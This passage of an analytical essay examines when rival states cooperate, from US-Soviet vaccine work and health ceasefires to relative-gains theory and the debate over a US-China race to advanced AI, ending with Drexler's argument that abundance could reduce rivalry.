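The United States and the Soviet Union worked together against polio before they did so against smallpox. By the mid-1950s the American virologist Albert Sabin had developed an oral polio vaccine. He needed to test it on a very large population, but many American children had already received Jonas Salk's injected vaccine. In 1956, with help from the State Department and its Soviet counterpart, the Soviet virologists Mikhail Chumakov and Anatoli Smorodintsev visited Sabin's laboratory in Cincinnati while a suspected KGB agent kept watch. Sabin travelled to Moscow the same year.

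Sabin then sent his virus strains to the Soviet Union on dry ice, and Chumakov's laboratory produced the vaccine in large quantities. When the health minister obstructed the trials, Chumakov appealed directly to the Kremlin, according to *Russian–United States vaccine science diplomacy* (Hotez, 2017). In 1959 the Soviet Union gave the vaccine to millions of children, and a WHO representative confirmed that it was safe and prevented polio. The United States licensed it soon afterwards. Other countries also adopted it, and polio cases worldwide have since fallen by 99.9%.

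Each side supplied something the other lacked. The Americans had the vaccine strains, and the Soviet Union had millions of unprotected children and a government willing to vaccinate them quickly. But the project took place during some of the worst years of the Cold War. Soviet troops crushed an uprising in Hungary in 1956, and in 1958 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev demanded that Western forces leave Berlin. In 1962, after the trials had succeeded, the two countries came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

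The United States and China also cooperated on folic acid research in the 1990s. Researchers knew that large doses of this vitamin could prevent neural tube defects, which are severe malformations of the brain and spine, in the babies of women who had already had an affected pregnancy. They wanted to know whether a smaller daily dose would work for women in general. Northern China had unusually high rates of these defects, so a study there could give a clear answer. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention worked with Beijing Medical University, and Chinese health workers offered women a daily pill containing 400 micrograms of folic acid, starting before pregnancy.

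Berry and colleagues (1999) reported the results for about 248,000 women. In the north, the rate of neural tube defects was 4.8 per 1,000 pregnancies among women who took no folic acid and 1.0 per 1,000 among those who took it around conception. In the south, where the defects were less common, the rate fell from 1.0 to 0.6. Women chose whether to take the pills, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but such differences alone can't easily explain a fall of nearly 80% in the north. Families everywhere could use the finding, and it gave neither military an advantage. The study continued through the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995 and 1996, when China fired missiles into waters near the island. The results appeared six months after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which the US government called a mistake.

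American scientists often cite the study as a success of the science agreement that Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed in 1979. The two governments renewed the agreement for decades, but it lapsed in August 2024 as American politicians worried that it helped China's military. In December they renewed it for five years in a narrower form. It now covers only basic research, which still includes joint studies of birth defects, and excludes critical and emerging technologies such as AI and quantum computing.

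### Ceasefires for health

Enemies in civil wars have sometimes stopped fighting so that health workers could work. In El Salvador, the United States armed the government against left-wing guerrillas. In 1985 James Grant, the head of UNICEF, persuaded President José Napoleón Duarte to accept a pause for vaccination, and the Catholic Church helped win the guerrillas' agreement. On three days that year, both sides held their fire while health workers vaccinated about 250,000 children against diseases such as polio and measles. The two sides repeated these pauses every year until the war ended in 1992.

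Carter, by then a former president, negotiated a longer truce in Sudan in March 1995. His foundation was trying to eradicate Guinea worm, a parasite that people catch by drinking contaminated water. The government and the southern rebels agreed to stop fighting for two months and then extended the truce to nearly six. Health workers used the time to hand out more than 200,000 cloth water filters and vaccinate children. The war then resumed and lasted until 2005.

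These truces did what they were meant to do. Both sides had children to protect, and neither lost much ground during a short pause. In El Salvador, repeated contact may have made later negotiations a little easier, but the war went on for almost seven years after the first vaccination day. By the time it ended, neither side expected to win and the Cold War was over, and both of these probably mattered much more than the earlier contact.

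### Covid-19 and the space station

Covid-19 gave the United States and China a much stronger common interest than smallpox had given the superpowers, since the virus was killing people in both countries. But the pandemic made relations worse. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, but their government was slow to share information about early cases. According to CSIS, WHO staff pressed for more information while praising China in public to keep communication open, and critics called the organisation too conciliatory. The United States accused the WHO of being "China-centric" and suspended its funding.

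The origin of the virus became a lasting dispute. In 2021, an international team working with Chinese scientists judged a laboratory leak extremely unlikely, but the WHO's director general said the question remained open. China rejected the WHO's plan for a second phase of the investigation. American intelligence agencies were divided on whether the virus had come from animals or a laboratory. An honest inquiry would have helped both China and the United States prevent another pandemic, but it might also have found one of them responsible for this one.

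The United States and China also competed over vaccines. China exported its own to many poorer countries, and its state media raised doubts about the safety of Western ones. Reuters reported in 2024 that the US military had used fake social media accounts to discredit a Chinese vaccine in the Philippines. China never approved the main Western vaccines for general use, although they probably protected people better than its own. President Trump began withdrawing the United States from the WHO in 2020, Joe Biden reversed the decision, and Trump restarted the withdrawal when he returned to office in January 2025. It took effect a year later.

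Several conditions that had helped against smallpox were missing during Covid. Both superpowers had eliminated smallpox at home, so they could give away vaccine without making their own citizens less safe, whereas early Covid vaccines were scarce everywhere. Nobody had blamed the Soviet Union for smallpox as China was blamed for Covid. Presidents and party leaders had largely ignored the smallpox campaign, but Covid dominated politics in both the United States and China. And the WHO could not easily serve as a neutral meeting place after the United States accused it of taking China's side.

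Cooperation on the International Space Station has so far survived a worse political rupture. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the head of its space agency suggested that without Russian engines the station might fall on the United States or Europe. But that July, NASA and the Russian agency agreed to carry each other's crew members, and within months an American flew on a Russian spacecraft and a Russian on an American one. The station depends on Russian engines to stay in orbit and on American solar panels for most of its power, so neither country could easily run it alone. Other joint projects were easier to abandon, and the European Space Agency dropped Russia from its Mars rover mission. Russia and the United States have kept the station running for more than four years since the invasion, but working together on it has not brought them closer to agreement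 on Ukraine.

### Did cooperation improve relations?

These cases show that rivals can achieve valuable things together without first settling their differences. Advocates of science diplomacy often make the stronger claim that such work improves political relations. Hotez, for example, writes that joint American and Russian work since the 1950s has improved foreign relations as well as science. He cites the vaccine projects, but he doesn't compare relations before and after them, or look at whether relations were worse in periods when the two countries did little together.

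The timing gives his claim little support. The Cuban missile crisis came after the polio trials. Tension grew during the last years of the smallpox campaign, and the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in the same month that experts certified eradication. Better relations may instead have led to the cooperation. Zhdanov's delegation went to Minneapolis because Khrushchev had adopted a policy of peaceful coexistence with the West, and CSIS itself describes the smallpox campaign partly as a practical application of détente, the easing of tensions between the superpowers.

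Relations might have been even worse without this work, though there is no way to test that. The projects did build trust between individuals. Venediktov came to trust Henderson, and scientists who knew each other could solve technical problems that might have embarrassed their governments. But the people who built this trust had little say over weapons. Neither Henderson's good relations with Moscow nor the shared laboratory work stopped the Soviet weapons programme, and Gorbachev denied that it existed even to leaders with whom he was negotiating large cuts in nuclear arms. Political disputes can also halt technical cooperation, as when China suspended climate talks with the United States in 2022 over Taiwan.

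The best-known cases are also a misleading sample. Proposals that a rival ignored, and joint projects that officials never dared to suggest, leave far less for historians to study. CSIS chose smallpox for a series on successful cooperation between rivals. It counts seven attempts to eradicate a human disease, and only the one against smallpox has succeeded, although polio and Guinea worm are now rare. Several of the others failed for biological reasons, which isn't evidence that rivals are bad at cooperating but does show that a project needs more than political agreement.

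The smallpox eradication effort, the most famous example of superpower cooperation, would have looked like a failure in 1964. The Soviet Union had proposed a plan that would benefit everyone, and the United States had declined to support it, largely because it was a Soviet idea that competed with an American one. Nine years passed between Zhdanov's speech and the start of the full campaign. At two million deaths a year, about 18 million people died of smallpox in that time. Rivalry was only one cause of the delay, since many experts doubted that eradication was possible and the WHO was busy with malaria.

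Vaccines are also unusually easy to share. A dose that protects a child in India doesn't help India or the donor country win a war. Edward Jenner introduced smallpox vaccination in 1796, so neither superpower was giving away a technological lead. If one had stopped donating, the other would have lost some help but been no less secure.

The Soviet Union gave away more than a billion doses of smallpox vaccine while developing smallpox as a weapon and lying about it. Sharing the vaccine did little to reduce its military strength, whereas honouring the ban on biological weapons would have meant giving up a capability that its leaders thought the Americans might secretly have kept. A state can renounce a source of power, as the United States did when it gave up its biological weapons, but the United States already had a large nuclear arsenal.

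Advanced AI resembles both the vaccine and the weapon. Its medical results can often be shared as the vaccine was, but a rival could gain power by secretly keeping or improving the most capable systems. Agreements on nuclear technology are a closer precedent for sharing or limiting these systems, because the same materials can fuel a power station or a bomb.

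## When does fear of the rival's gain outweigh a shared gain?

A government may refuse a deal that would benefit its country because the deal would help a rival more. Political scientists distinguish a state's absolute gain from its relative gain, which is measured against a rival's. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz argued that states have to care about relative gains because no world government protects them from one another. When two insecure states could both gain by cooperating, each has to ask which will gain more, since the other might use a larger share to weaken or destroy it.

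### Counting the rival's gain

Joseph Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, put this argument into a formula. A state values a deal at

*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*),

where *V* is its own gain, *W* is the rival's gain, and *k* is its sensitivity to the gap between them.

Suppose a joint AI project would bring the United States 10 points and China 14, while refusing it would bring neither anything. The United States then values the project at 10 − 4*k*, where *k* is the weight it gives to China gaining 4 points more. If it cares only about its own gain, *k* is 0 and the project is worth 10 points. At a *k* of 1 the project is worth 6, and at 2.5 it is worth nothing. Above 2.5 the United States refuses, even though it gives up 10 points.

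A small concession from China can make such a deal acceptable to the United States. With *k* at 4, the United States values the project at −6. Each point that China transfers to the United States raises the American gain by 1 and narrows the gap by 2. Together these changes are worth 9 to the United States, so two-thirds of a point is enough. Grieco expected states to trade concessions like this until the deal left the balance between them roughly unchanged.

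He expected *k* to be higher between old adversaries than between allies, higher in military matters than in economic ones, higher for a state in decline, and higher when a state can easily turn the gains into power. By that last condition, a rival's lead in AI should cause more concern than its gains from a medical cure. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that China's population over 60 is nearly as large as the entire US population, so an Alzheimer's drug might well help more Chinese patients than American ones. Hardly anyone in Washington would block the drug for that reason, because healthier pensioners in China don't threaten the United States.

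Concern about relative gains can also turn a trust dilemma back into a prisoner's dilemma. In the first section's example, mutual restraint gave each state 3 points, while a state that raced alone got 2 and left its rival with −1. Grieco's formula adds 3*k* to the value of racing alone. Once *k* exceeds one third, racing is the better choice even against a rival that is certain to hold back. If the shared danger takes 4 points from each state instead of 2, *k* has to exceed 1 for racing to be the better choice against such a rival.

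Duncan Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that concern for relative gains hinders cooperation when only two states matter, but he argued that the effect quickly weakens with more states. Suppose the joint AI project leaves the United States 4 points behind China but, because other countries gain nothing, 10 points ahead of everyone else. If China accounts for only half of American worries about rivals, the project improves the overall American position, and concern for relative gains becomes a reason to accept it. The gap with China outweighs the lead over other countries only if China accounts for more than five-sevenths of those worries. This is a strong reply to Grieco in trade, where there are many competitors, but it is weaker in AI, where American officials worry about one country far more than any other.

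Robert Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) leaves out *k*. The states in his model care only about their own welfare, but they can go to war. If war would do little enough damage, a state may refuse an unequal deal because its partner could use the larger gain to defeat it later. If war would be ruinous for both, the partner cannot use its gain that way, and the state can safely accept the smaller share.

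Nuclear weapons would make a war between the United States and China ruinous, so on Powell's reasoning both should be able to tolerate unequal gains from most uses of AI. The exception would be AI that could disarm a nuclear power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe how AI might locate missiles and submarines or disable the systems that command them, and add that a government might panic if it merely believed its rival could do this. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, doubt that even radically advanced AI could neutralise a nuclear deterrent, since many Chinese systems are not networked and so would be hard to reach by cyberattack. If they are right, much of the military reason for worrying about relative gains disappears.

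### Prizes that rivals cannot split

War is destructive, so two governments that could foresee its outcome should prefer to settle on similar terms without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why they sometimes fail to. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100 points. Each has an even chance of winning a war, which would do 10 points of damage to each side. Fighting is worth 40 points to each on average, so both would do better with any division that gives each side between 40 and 60. Fearon found three reasons why they might fail to reach such a bargain. They may bluff about their strength, they may not trust each other to keep an agreement, or what they are disputing may be impossible to divide.

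If one state must get all the territory, the other gets nothing and would rather fight for an expected 40 points. Fearon thought truly indivisible prizes were rare, because the winner can usually compensate the loser with money or concessions elsewhere. Land is easy to divide on a map, but it becomes indivisible when leaders tell their citizens that every part of it is sacred, as Chinese leaders do about Taiwan. A technological lead is indivisible by definition, since two states cannot both be ahead. They could agree to stay level, but then the leader would have to give up its lead. A cure does not raise this problem, because both states can benefit from it.

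Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that even an indivisible prize need not cause a war. Suppose two states want a territory worth 100 points, and each expects 40 from fighting. They could toss a coin for it, which would be worth 50 to each. But the loser of the toss would then have a reason to fight. The real obstacle is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides would accept fails because one of them will later be able and tempted to break it.

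Large, rapid shifts in power create the same problem. Suppose the territory yields 10 points a year for ten years, and a war would lose China 10 points whether or not it won. China has an even chance of winning today, but next year the United States will complete a decisive AI system and China's chance will fall to one in ten. War now is worth 0.5 × 100 − 10, or 40 points, to China. The United States offers to share the territory equally, which would bring China 50 points over the decade. But next year, fighting for the remaining 90 points would be worth 0.1 × 90 − 10, or −1, to China, so its threat of war would be empty and the United States could keep everything. The United States can hand over at most this year's 10 points before the shift, so China does better by attacking now, although both countries would prefer the equal split if anyone could guarantee it.

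If China's chances fell slowly, the United States could compensate China for each year's small loss. The speed of the change therefore matters as much as its size, and in some forecasts of AI development, the change happens within months.

### Acting early

A state that expects to fall behind could steal the leader's models, sabotage its data centres or attack them over the internet, all without firing a missile. Katzke and Futerman (2024) suggest in *The Manhattan Trap* that it might also launch a limited strike, gambling that the conflict would not escalate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count preventive war among the main dangers of a race, particularly if the leader cannot credibly promise not to use its AI to dominate others. American technologists have sometimes made that promise harder to believe. In a 2024 essay that Amadori and colleagues quote, Anthropic's Dario Amodei hoped that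 democracies could turn superior AI into an "eternal 1991", a year known in Beijing as the one in which the Soviet Communist Party lost power and the Soviet Union broke up.

The United States would face the same temptation if China were about to pull ahead. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, advises the US government to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks. It also advises preparing to steal the technology if China develops AGI first.

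Governments have resisted this temptation before. In 1963, the Kennedy administration considered attacking China's nuclear facilities and sounded out the Soviet Union about helping, but the Soviets weren't interested. President Johnson's advisers later decided against a unilateral strike, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. The United States remained far superior in nuclear weapons for years afterwards, so it could wait without losing its deterrent. A government that expected to lose its deterrent within a year might decide differently.

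In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed that each state should stand ready to disable any rival project that came close to superintelligence. They hoped this threat would create stability by deterring states from trying to build it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might buy time, but only if both governments already believe that they will face sabotage. They also warn that if AI developers learn to resist hackers, states may be left with only the threat of missile strikes. A government might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed that its rival was training a forbidden system there.

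### When protection looks like a threat

Fear can build up even when neither state wants to dominate the other. Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) describes how a state can make its neighbours less safe by protecting itself. The neighbours respond with protective steps of their own, and every state may end up spending more and feeling less secure. The dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and the same weapons serve for both. It is mild when states can rely on defences such as fortifications, which can't be used to invade.

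AI is closer to the bad case, because a model that finds flaws in software can help its owner repair them or break into a rival's systems, and outsiders cannot easily tell which the owner intends. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that it is unclear whether AI will favour attackers or defenders in cyberspace. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful, because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI. That would be true of a secret military programme, but it is less likely while the most advanced developers are companies that sell their models to the public and train them in ordinary commercial data centres.

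Arbel and Tokson add that talk of a race makes the dilemma worse. Each government takes the other's spending as proof of hostile intent, and its own response then looks like proof to the other.

### The case for keeping a lead

Many American politicians regard a lead over China as essential. In July 2025, the White House opened its AI Action Plan by declaring that the United States was in a race for "global dominance" in AI. Arbel and Tokson collect similar statements from both parties. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to adopt AI quickly, and said that moving too slowly was riskier than using systems that don't reliably do what people intend. Chuck Schumer, the leading Democrat in the Senate, warned that a country falling behind in AI would fall behind in everything.

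Vice President JD Vance applied this argument to a moratorium on AI development. He feared that if the United States stopped to work on safety and China didn't, Americans could end up "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. Other critics of a moratorium also argue that a pause restrains only those who observe it, so an official who doubts that China would stop has a good reason not to stop first.

Some advocates of a lead in AI also care about who would hold the power. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that democracies must stay ahead because AI will soon let authoritarian governments repress their citizens on an unprecedented scale and may change the balance of power among nations. Anthropic profits from that policy, but this doesn't make its warning wrong. China's government already censors and monitors its citizens extensively, and better AI would make both easier.

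Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essays reportedly influenced Washington, argued that a lead is also good for safety, because a country that is well ahead can slow down when the work becomes dangerous without being overtaken. He also expected a decisive lead to make agreement possible. Once China saw that it couldn't win, the United States could offer to share AI's peaceful benefits and leave China's government alone in return for limits on dangerous systems.

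Powell's work shows the difficulty with this plan. By the time the United States could make such an offer, it would no longer need China's consent, and China could do little to enforce American promises. If Chinese leaders foresaw this, they would have a reason to resist before the American lead became decisive. The plan might still work if American leaders kept their word, or if they handed over something valuable while China could still resist.

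### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start by accepting much of the case for racing, including the claim that AGI would let its owner dominate everyone else. They then revise the payoffs step by step, using numbers meant only to show their order. The table applies these numbers to the United States, and China's payoffs mirror them.

| Outcome for the United States | Case for racing | With higher risks | With a less decisive lead |
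|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither races** | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Only the US races** | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| **Only China races** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Both race** | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because it would increase several separate dangers. Even if researchers learned to make AI do what its operators intend, a preventive war could still break out, or a small group could use obedient AI to seize power. A race would also make safety research less useful, since a test showing that a new system is dangerous does little good if the developer is under too much competitive pressure to stop. Supporters of racing reply that researchers need advanced models to study, and that such models can help with the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this may be right, but argue that faster machines wouldn't shorten the time needed for political agreements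 and new laws.

The value of racing alone is lowered from 4 to 3 because winning might not bring domination. A system might overwhelm opponents that have today's AI but not a rival only slightly behind. A rival could also steal the leader's model or sabotage the project before it is finished.

These changes alone don't make restraint the better choice. In the last column, if China holds back, the United States gets 3 points whether or not it races. If China races, the United States gets 1 point by racing and 0 by holding back, so racing is never worse. The argument also depends on the claim that American racing makes China more likely to race. Suppose China would certainly race if the United States did, but would race with probability *q* if the United States held back. Racing is then worth 1 point and restraint is worth 3(1 − *q*), so restraint is better if *q* is below two-thirds. An official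 who thinks China will race regardless can accept every number in the last column and still want to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider that situation unrealistic and take no position on whether a state should race in it. They rely on verification and sanctions to make a rival's restraint more likely.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by Abiri (2025), a law professor in China, asks whether abandoning safety rules would help a country win the AI race, leaving open whether the race is real. He argues that the country would give up lasting protection for a short-lived advantage. The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. He also argues that clear rules can attract investment by reducing uncertainty, and that deregulation would leave dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, available to everyone.

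Arbel and Tokson explain why leads in AI tend to be short. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. The company revealed little about its methods, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Rivals can also train models on answers from a leader's model. Anthropic says that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Some technologies are much harder to copy. Leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades because these technologies depend on factories and on practical skills that can't be learned from published papers.

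This evidence counts against a permanent lead under present conditions, but it doesn't show that a short lead is worthless. The leader also keeps making progress, and believers in the dominance doctrine expect even a lead of months to become decisive once AI improves itself. Arbel and Tokson reply that self-improvement will probably run into diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity, and that a rival's AI could start improving itself soon afterwards. Neither side can settle this from experience yet, because no country has had AI that did most of the research needed to improve it.

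### Is there a race?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, thinks much of the talk of a race is misleading. He and the philosopher Stephen Cave warned about the dangers of such talk in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2017). In 2025 he called the idea of a US-China race to a decisive advantage "the most dangerous fiction", because governments that believe it may start the race it describes. He and Kristy Loke argued in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (The Wire China, 2025) that American companies are racing one another and using China to justify it.

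A later article by one of his co-authors, Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, describes how companies have used the story. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official concluded that it was a sales pitch. In 2024, opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests warned that it would let China take the lead. In its submission on the 2025 AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to argue for new data centres and looser copyright rules.

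The companies' interests are a good reason to check their claims, but they don't show that the claims are false. Firms have drawn opposite conclusions from the same story. Anthropic wants tighter limits on chip sales to China, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America wins by selling its technology to the world. The companies' critics have backers too. Transformer, for example, discloses that its main funder is a foundation with close links to Anthropic.

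The word "race" can also mean different things in Washington. Under Joe Biden, influential officials worried about who would build AGI first. Several of Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was near, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defined winning as having the world run on American technology. Because both countries can profit from selling AI abroad, a contest for customers is much easier to tolerate than one whose winner could disarm the loser.

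The evidence about China's aims is mixed. The government's AI+ plan of August 2025 sets out how to spread AI through industry, science and public services, and Transformer notes that it never mentions AGI or superintelligence. VandeHei summarises the plan's goal as putting AI into 90% of the economy by 2030. The five-year plan published in March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has not pooled the country's computing power in one large project, which it probably would do if it were racing to build superintelligence. According to Brookings, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together announced $650 billion in AI spending for 2026, far more than Chinese developers can afford.

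The Jamestown Foundation, an American research group that follows Chinese policy, argues in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025) that general AI is now central to China's plans. China's national AI plan of 2017 already listed theories of general AI among its research aims, and the city of Beijing helped found an institute for general AI in 2020. In April 2025, Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, to "win the advantage" in AI, and in September Alibaba's chief executive called superintelligence the ultimate goal. On this reading, advanced research and wide use of AI support each other, so evidence that China is pursuing wide use doesn't count against its pursuit of advanced research. A study of Wuhan by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also treats the use of AI in a working city as a route to general AI.

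Some of the Jamestown Foundation's evidence doesn't fully support its conclusion. Xi's words show that he wants China to compete in AI, but not that superintelligence is the goal. The Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose" AI, so a plan to use general models in factories may refer to ordinary AI. CNAS, more cautiously, finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but isn't the guiding aim that it is in Silicon Valley, and thinks it may never become one.

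In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's main theoretical journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. The AI safety researcher Jacques Thibodeau (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Chinese laboratories now discuss self-improving AI openly, and that the company Zhipu wants its next model to train itself fully. His impression is that Chinese companies increasingly believe in human-level AI but not yet in superintelligence. The older claim that China's policy advisers regard AGI as remote may therefore be becoming outdated.

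At an event in 2025, Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University asked why America's lead in AI had not done more to destabilise relations with China. He said that if he were Xi and took the laboratories' forecasts seriously, he would find the lead nearly intolerable. *China's AI Strategy* (Rinehart, 2025) takes the question as a sign of how differently the two countries think about AI. In Powell's terms, a state that expected a sudden and permanent loss of power would have a strong reason to act early, and China has made no visible attempt to stop American development by force. Its leaders may not expect such a loss, but they may also believe that they can catch up, or fear a nuclear war more than falling behind.

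China's leaders may want superintelligence even though they have no crash programme to build it, since they may lack the chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, says that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less money than their American rivals. The strategy might change if they had more of both. Chinese companies could also build dangerously capable AI without orders from Xi, just as American companies have led development without orders from the president.

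## Would great abundance make rivalry less worthwhile?

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks advanced AI could make rivalry less worthwhile by making every country enormously richer. A fair share of the world's wealth would then be nearly as good as a dominant one, and fighting for more would risk a great deal to gain little. Governments that fear a rival's gains usually assume that a larger share is worth a serious risk. Drexler (2018) made this case in a London talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, and developed it in a 2024 essay of the same title. In economics, a Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Drexler's "Paretotopia" is a future that almost everyone would strongly prefer to the present.

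### From a fixed total to a thousandfold increase

Drexler starts with a zero-sum situation in which two parties divide a fixed total of resources, say half each. If the total grows by 50%, both can gain, but if one party seized 90% of the new total, the other would be left with 0.15 of the original total, far less than the 0.5 it had before. Each still has a strong reason to grab more and to fear that the other will.

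If two parties each hold half of a total that then grows a thousandfold, a party left with only 10% still has 200 times its original holding. The division may be unfair, but both parties are far better off. Drexler notes that the world economy has typically grown by about 3.5% a year. At that rate, a 50% increase takes about 12 years and a thousandfold increase takes about 200, so no government has ever had to plan for a thousandfold increase. He thinks AI could bring such growth within the period that leaders plan for.

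Drexler measures the value, or utility, of resources on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling adds the same amount. A rise from $100,000 to $200,000 counts for as much as one from $100 million to $200 million. On this scale, growth from 0.5 to 500 adds about 6.9 units of utility, while growth from 500 to 900 adds only about 0.6.

He also warns in his talk that "greed brings risk". A party that tries to take nearly everything will meet resistance, and a war between great powers could destroy far more than the extra share is worth. Each party therefore does best to seek a division the others consider reasonably fair.

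### How sure of victory would a state have to be?

An illustration with invented numbers shows how the argument works. Two countries each start with 0.5 of a total of 1, and the total then grows to *T*. Each country can take half of the new total peacefully or fight for 90% of it. If it fights and loses, it stays at 0.5. With logarithmic utility and a chance of victory *p*, fighting is better when

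*p* × ln(0.9*T*) + (1 − *p*) × ln(0.5) > ln(0.5*T*),

which simplifies to *p* > ln *T* / ln(1.8*T*).

If the total grows to 1.5, fighting is worthwhile at any chance of victory above 41%. If it grows to 1,000, the chance has to exceed 92%.

Going from 50% to 90% of the total adds the same utility in both cases, ln 1.8 or about 0.59, because it multiplies a country's resources by 1.8. But the country has more to lose when the total is larger. If it loses the fight, it gives up about 0.41 units of utility when the total grows to 1.5, and 6.9 when the total grows to 1,000.

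Drexler acknowledges in a footnote that a logarithmic scale doesn't shrink the gap between a fair share and a dominant one, but he thinks people would still see it as smaller. Someone living on $100,000 a year would care much more about doubling that income than about whether a windfall brought $100 million or $200 million a year. This is plausible for personal spending, but it assumes a single decision about the whole change. A thousandfold increase could also arrive as about 17 successive increases of 50%. A government that looked only one increase ahead would then need just a 41% chance of victory each time.

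The result also depends on what happens to the loser, as the table shows.

| What the loser has after the war | Chance of victory needed if the total grows to 1.5 | Chance needed if it grows to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **Its original 0.5** | 41% | 92% |
| **10% of the enlarged total** | 73% | 73% |
| **1% of what it started with** | 90% | 95% |

If the loser still receives 10% of the enlarged total, growth doesn't change the incentive to fight, because it raises the value of peace, victory and defeat by the same amount. Abundance discourages war only if losing would keep a country from sharing in it. If defeat would be ruinous anyway, as it probably would be in a nuclear war, abundance adds little to the existing deterrent. If utility rose in proportion to resources rather than logarithmically, the thresholds in the first row would be 29% and 56%.

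Could a government ever be 92% sure of winning? Drexler (2025) argues in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* that none can be confident today, because AI research moves in unexpected directions and rivals hide what they know. When the United States discovered the Chinese hacking operation Volt Typhoon in 2023, the hackers had been inside critical American infrastructure for years. Armies have also often misjudged new weapons, and none has fought a war with advanced AI on both sides. This uncertainty is a good reason for caution, but leaders have started many wars with more confidence than the evidence justified.

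### Status, power and sacred land

Some things stay scarce however rich people become. A positional good is one whose value depends on how much of it other people have, such as a high rank or the best house on a street. Being the world's most powerful country is also a positional good, because only one country can hold that position no matter how much economies grow.

The desire for ordinary goods may not run out either. In 1930, the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a century people in the leading economies would be four to eight times as rich and might work 15 hours a week. They did become that rich, but full-time employees still work more than twice that. People have found new things to want, and many also compare themselves with their neighbours.

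Drexler replies that some wants have limits, and that many people can use the same software or film without leaving less for others. He also thinks people could keep their relative positions while everyone became rich. In his talk's example, billionaires build starships while the world's poorest have only orbital spacecraft. That might satisfy a government that wants prestige along with a high standard of living. But a government that wants power over others can get it only if those others have less, and Drexler concedes that this desire is still a problem.

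Drexler (2025), in *Coercive Cooperation*, gives each state 95 points if both cooperate. If one dominates the other, the winner gets 100 and the loser −100. On these numbers, a state would need a 97.5% chance of victory to prefer a fight for domination to cooperation. But Drexler admits in a footnote that the small gap between 95 and 100 may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary, reclaiming sacred national soil". If those joys made victory worth 200 points, a 65% chance would be enough, and at 300 points, 49% would be.

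Territory is a hard case for Drexler's argument. In 2018, he predicted that fighting over resources in the South China Sea would come to look absurd. Abundance might well make the oil and fish there unimportant. But cheap energy wouldn't change China's interest in the sea's shipping routes and in room for its submarines, or its claim that the islands are ancient Chinese land.

Psychologists call things that people refuse to trade for material benefits sacred values. *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Sacred Values and Vulnerability to Violent Extremism* lists the nation and holy land as examples. *What Sustains Wars* warns that trying to buy off devoted fighters could backfire, and expects businesslike bargaining to fail in conflicts of this kind. Some of the evidence comes from extreme groups. *Neuroimaging ‘will to fight’ for sacred values* reports brain scans of people who supported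 Lashkar-e-Taiba, an armed Islamist group. A region involved in deliberate control was less active when they made choices about sacred values than when they made other choices. Senior officials in Beijing and Washington may weigh potential losses more carefully, although they also answer to citizens who hold such values.

Research on ordinary Israelis and Palestinians gives more reason for hope. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* surveyed representative samples of both peoples and found that both preferred 55 of 256 possible peace deals to the status quo. The most popular deals brought practical benefits such as freedom of movement and the release of prisoners, but also addressed identity through access to holy sites and recognition of Israel as the nation state of the Jewish people. Material gains may therefore help settle a dispute over sacred land if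 the deal respects what each side holds sacred, though public support for such deals hasn't ended this conflict.

### Wealth turned into weapons

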